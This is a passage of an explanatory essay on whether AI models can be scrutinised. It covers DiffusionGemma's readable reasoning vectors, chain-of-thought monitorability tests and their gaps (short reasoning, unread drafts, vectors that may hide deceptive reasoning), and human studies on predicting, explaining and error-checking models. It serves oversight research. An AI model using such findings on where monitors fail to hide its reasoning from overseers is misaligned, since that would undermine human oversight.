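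The model may also settle on an answer before it finishes the reasoning. In the follow-up study, researchers replaced parts of the reasoning with random tokens to test whether the answer changed. On easy problems, the answer often stayed the same, and it had settled before the reasoning was complete. On harder problems, the answer depended more on the reasoning and settled later. The finished text looks the same in both cases, so the intermediate drafts give a reader more information than a chain of thought would.

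In their summary, the researchers say they still consider DiffusionGemma less algorithmically transparent than similar models that write one token at a time. The technical report nevertheless cites both their paper and the one by Asaria and colleagues for the claim that readable vectors preserve "the model's algorithmic transparency". The experiments on the vectors instead support a claim about variable transparency. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had warned of this gap between the two kinds of transparency before DiffusionGemma came out, saying that text diffusion might keep opaque serial depth low but lose the explanation that a chain of thought provides.

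### Monitorability

Engels and colleagues also compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 on the public version of the monitorability tests by Guan and colleagues. A monitor read each model's reasoning and answer, but not the intermediate drafts, and did about equally well with both. DiffusionGemma's chains of thought were shorter in every test, which would normally make it harder to monitor.

The comparison covers only six of the twelve datasets. It excludes five because at least one of the models didn't respond enough to the researchers' intervention, and another because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in it. That last dataset was the only test of whether a monitor can spot misbehaviour from the properties of an outcome.

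Response length matters too. On AIME, a mathematics competition, DiffusionGemma's responses average about 6,400 tokens, or 25 canvases. Each canvas is fixed before the next begins, so over a long response the model works much like an ordinary one that writes 256 tokens at a time. Engels and colleagues didn't test reasoning that fits within one canvas, and they point out that monitors might do worse on it. Future models may have larger canvases that hold more of their reasoning.

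A monitor could also read the drafts, but this would take a lot of compute. For a 256-token passage, the top eight tokens at every position over twelve steps add up to 24,576 tokens. Engels and colleagues didn't try this in a working monitor.

### How far the results generalise

Engels and colleagues don't claim that text diffusion is transparent in general. DiffusionGemma inherited its language from Gemma 4, and its formula for S(t) pulls the vectors towards those of ordinary tokens. A model with a different design, or much more reinforcement learning on final results, might pass on vectors that nobody could translate. They also call their argument for readable vectors "not airtight", because someone who labels a vector with a few sensible words may mistake deceptive reasoning for something harmless.

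The follow-up study includes the same reservation. It mentions CODI, an existing model whose reasoning vectors aren't clearly mixtures of tokens, so keeping the most likely tokens might not work there. Models of this kind have not yet outperformed those that reason in text. Engels and colleagues want developers to repeat their tests on each new design, and suggest using natural language autoencoders or activation oracles for vectors that simpler methods can't decode.

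## What people catch when they inspect a readable model

In the tests of DiffusionGemma, software or another language model did most of the reading. Researchers who call a model readable often don't test whether people can read it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented temporal logic, a notation for rules about what happens over time, as interpretable to people. They found 25, and none had tested whether anyone apart from the authors could interpret the results.

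The experiments that do involve people measure at least three abilities. For the door lock's rule table, these would be:

- Predicting the output: after two wrong tries and another wrong code, say what the lock will do.
- Explaining a transition: say which earlier entries led to the siren and which made no difference.
- Finding an error: notice that in the faulty lock, a third wrong code leads back to "no wrong tries".

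A person can do one of these without the others. For example, someone who follows the faulty table step by step will correctly predict that the siren stays silent but may never notice that it should have sounded.

### Predicting the output

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can run a model by hand, which Lipton called simulatability. The 1,000 participants, recruited online, worked with decision trees, logistic regressions (which turn a weighted sum into a probability) and very small neural networks. The data were artificial, so nobody could answer from general knowledge. For the regressions and networks, participants filled in a worksheet showing which numbers to multiply and add. They then had to predict the model's answer if one input changed slightly, without a new blank worksheet.

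Slack and colleagues compared the models by counting the operations a computer performs for a given input. In a decision tree, each branch takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended, and comparing the value with a threshold. Reaching the end takes two more. An answer five branches down takes 17 operations, and one ten branches down in the same tree takes 32. So how hard a model is to follow depends on the input as well as the model.

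As the number of operations rose, people took longer and made more mistakes. The results also fitted the common view that trees and logistic regressions are easier to follow than neural networks. People could no longer do the tasks with the largest networks in the study, although these had fewer than the fifteen neurons in Minsky's version of the lock. Slack and colleagues also describe earlier work by Lage and colleagues, who tested 900 people on sets of if-then rules. More complicated rules slowed people down but did not significantly lower their accuracy.

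Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a model. She may want to check the calculation and argue about how the score would change if one fact about the client were different. Running the model would help her do both, but it wouldn't show whether the model gives each fact the right weight.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, compared models that differed only in how they looked to the user. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the first, everyone saw the same New York apartments and the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. The model used either two or all eight of the displayed features of each apartment. The two-feature formula started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each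 bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

Participants guessed each prediction before seeing it. People who could see the two-feature formula guessed best, while those who could see the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula.

Better guesses didn't lead to better use of the model. On ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature one. On average, they would have come closer to the true prices by copying the model.

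### Noticing a bad prediction

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included apartments for which the model's predictions were much too high. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Anyone who could see the formula could work out that the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the price. Yet in the first experiment, people who could see it corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. The later experiments looked for the reason:

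| Experiment | People | What was different | Did people with a visible formula correct the price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, closer to the US average | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Nobody guessed the model's prediction, and half the people saw a warning about the unusual layout | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

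Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who saw the formula had so many numbers to look at that they overlooked the apartment's strange layout. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who could see the formula guessed a high price, which may have raised their own estimate. The fourth experiment removed the guessing and the difference remained, so guessing can't be the whole explanation. The warning worked, which supports the idea that people had not noticed the layout.

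In a milder case, an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula had no significant effect on how far people departed from the model's prediction. But people with no model came closer to the real price than people who had one.

The visible formula distracted the participants, so showing people a formula can't be assumed to make them more alert. But the participants' job was to price apartments, so these results provide less evidence about people who examine a formula to find its faults. The formula did help the researchers do that. They saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments accordingly, which they write would have been harder with a black box.

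### Checking whether rules guarantee a result

In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, the only task for the 62 participants was to look for faults in rules for robots that play capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red robots, which never move. Participants saw a map and a specification, which is a set of constraints on where the blue robots may go and when. They had to decide whether every plan that obeys the specification wins. If not, they also had to say whether no plan can obey it or some plan that obeys it loses.

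The example below is invented. It uses the simpler game that Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) designed for a follow-up, also titled *STL*. The robot wins if it reaches the goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. It starts at column 1, row 1. The goal is at column 8, row 1, and a red player stands at column 5, row 4. As a formula, the specification is:

```
F[0,30](x = 8 ∧ y = 1) ∧ G[0,20](y < 3)
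```

F means "at some time in this interval" and G means "at every time in this interval". In words:

```
EVENTUALLY, from time 0 to time 30:
    X = 8 AND Y = 1
AND
ALWAYS, from time 0 to time 20:
    Y < 3
```

The specification is invalid because its second rule lapses after time 20. A robot that walks straight along row 1 reaches the goal at time 7, well away from the red player. But a robot could also pace back and forth in row 2 until the rule lapses, step up next to the red player and still reach the goal before time 30. Changing the 20 to 30 would make the specification valid.

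Siu and colleagues showed people their specifications as formulas, indented English or decision trees. On average, people answered 45% of the 30 questions correctly, and the standard deviation of individual scores was 20 percentage points. Half of all the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although people tended to prefer the English version. This fits older studies by Vinter and colleagues, which Siu and colleagues summarise. In those studies, computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language, often fell back on the shortcuts people use in conversation, especially when a specification referred to real things. Translating a formula into English may therefore make it more familiar without helping people work out what it implies.

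People who knew more about formal methods, the field that uses such logics, scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 people who rated their familiarity at 4 or 5 out of 5 were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. An inspector's confidence would therefore be a poor guide to whether she had missed something.

Participants also approved specifications more often than not, both when the specification was valid and when it let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the example, someone doing this could stop after finding the straight walk along row 1.

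Checking a single run is easier. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how researchers and learners understand linear temporal logic, a related notation. Siu and colleagues reanalysed part of this data, in which people had judged whether one sequence of events obeyed a formula, and found higher scores than in their own experiment. The participants had more training and only two answers to choose from, but they also had to check only one sequence rather than every sequence the rules allow. Participants still found mismatches harder to recognise than matches.

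### Making people show their work

Hurley and colleagues tried to improve people's judgement by making them work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. One group only answered. The other two groups first had to draw paths for the robot, either three winning paths before answering "valid" or one losing path before answering "invalid". Every path was supposed to obey the specification, and for one of these two groups, software rejected paths that didn't.

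| Group | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths that software checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, but the differences between them were not significant. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up, which left only 13 to 15 in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Drawing paths clearly took more time, and several people found it confusing or frustrating.

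The task may explain part of the weak result. A single losing path proves that a specification is invalid, but three winning paths are only weak evidence that it is valid. In the example, a person who answers "valid" too quickly could draw three slightly different walks along the bottom rows, which all follow the rules but don't show whether a losing path exists. When specifications were invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules than people who answered correctly. Some people therefore answered correctly without finding the actual flaw, because the losing path they drew was one the specification didn't allow.

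One participant had a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught and check whether the rules would stop it. If they did, the only remaining question was whether the robot had to reach the goal in time. In the example, this method quickly raises the question of what happens after time 20. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who look for such gaps in their work, like lawyers and compliance officers.

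Most participants in both experiments were new to formal methods, the game was artificial, and each person took part in a single session. The experts whom Dalrymple and colleagues want to audit world models would have more training and time, but also much more to read. Hurley and colleagues' longest specification has 97 symbols, while PoE-World's model of one Atari game has over 4,000 lines. Neither experiment used program code. Many more people can read code than temporal logic, so a programmer might do better with the lock program than these participants did with formulas.

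The results still count against the common argument that a model is open to scrutiny because each of its symbols has a known meaning. Everyone who saw the English version could read the words, but the difficulty was working out everything the words allowed. A study by Bollin and colleagues, which Siu and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern among students. They identified symbols in Z correctly 89% of the time, but scored 79% on logical implications and 63% on incomplete operations.

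### Saying which step led to which

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell how one sentence in a chain of thought depends on earlier ones. They used reasoning by two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on 15 school maths problems. In one of these, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the weekly total. Partway through, it writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to say which of four earlier sentences this one depended on:

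| Option | Sentence |
|---|---|
| A | "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?" |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | "First, let's understand the components here." |

The correct answer is C, though B looks like the obvious one because it contains the number. Levy and colleagues found the answer by deleting one earlier sentence at a time, keeping the others, and having the model write the next sentence again with randomness turned off. Without C, the model began a different sentence about what to find first, while deleting A, B or D didn't change the sentence's meaning. As a hint, participants saw how the sentence would change.

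Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions, and 29% of their answers were correct, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%. People with a background in science or experience with AI did no better, nor did those who spent longer on a question. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time, so readers who agree may still all be wrong.

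The average combines a score of 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with a score of 21% on Qwen-3's, which is below chance. Levy and colleagues conclude that people should investigate reasoning text rather than take it at face value.

That advice seems right, but the test only identifies sentences whose removal changes the next sentence, which is narrower than whether readers understand the reasoning. If the text contains the same fact twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, even if the model uses both. The 60 metres also appears in the problem, so the model could normally take the number from B but get it from the problem when B is deleted. The test also covers only the next sentence. With C deleted, the model might have written "Each sprint is 60 meters" one sentence later.

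The low scores therefore show that people can't predict the effect of deleting a sentence, but not that they misunderstand the argument in the text. An inspector needs to make such predictions to say which step caused a bad decision, or which one to change to prevent it. The maths problems were also very easy for the models, and DiffusionGemma, at least, relied less on its written reasoning when problems were easy. On harder problems, people might find the dependencies in the reasoning easier to see, or much harder because there would be more of them.

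Of the three abilities, these experiments give the least support to explaining a transition. People can predict the output of a small model, and they can find some errors, though not reliably and with a tendency to approve. Levy and colleagues had to rerun the model with a sentence removed to find the right answers, because careful reading could not supply them.

### When another AI does the reading

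If people miss errors and run out of time, another AI system could examine the model and summarise what it found. It isn't obvious that this counts as human scrutiny, which means that a person examines the states or rules directly.

One argument for counting inspection with tools as human scrutiny is that people have always inspected things with tools. The locksmith needs matrix algebra to read the scrambled lock, but we would still say the locksmith scrutinised it. Zednik argues that better tools extend what people can do. Developers already have language models read chains of thought for them.

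The experiments with people also suggest how a tool could help. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' fourth experiment, a warning about unusual layouts removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. The researchers wrote the warning themselves, but they suggest training a second model to flag such cases. Hurley and colleagues propose software that shows human examiners edge cases, such as paths that only just obey a specification. In both proposals, the tool picks out cases for a person to inspect.

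The argument against relying on a summary is that a reader can't tell from the summary alone whether it describes the model faithfully. In the tests of natural language autoencoders, even a language model could barely tell true accounts of an activation from slightly falsified ones. People may also be too easily reassured. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of experiments on explainable AI, which found that people performed very poorly even when their trust and sense of understanding increased. Participants who lean towards "valid" when they read the rules themselves are unlikely to become stricter when an AI tells them there are no problems.

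Each argument is right about one kind of report. Suppose an AI reports that the robot's specification is invalid because the robot can wait until time 20 and then step next to the red player. A person can check that path against the two rules in under a minute. She has then scrutinised the rules herself, although she might never have found the path on her own. If the AI reports only that the specification is valid, there is no path for her to check. She could ask for a proof and have separate software check it, as the Safeguarded AI programme planned. Otherwise she has to rely on the AI's track record. Durán and Formanek would accept a good enough track record as grounds for trust, but she would be trusting the AI without examining the rules herself.

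People can scrutinise the AI's record by sampling its work, as Levy and colleagues did in their study. A language model decided whether each rewritten sentence meant the same as the original, and the researchers reviewed 200 of its judgements by hand and agreed with all of them. If those 200 were a random sample, the error rate is probably below about 1.5%, which is a good reason to trust the judgements nobody read. Sampling was practical because checking one judgement only means comparing two sentences. It is less practical when an AI reports that it found no fault in 4,000 lines of code, because checking even one such report means reading all 4,000 lines.
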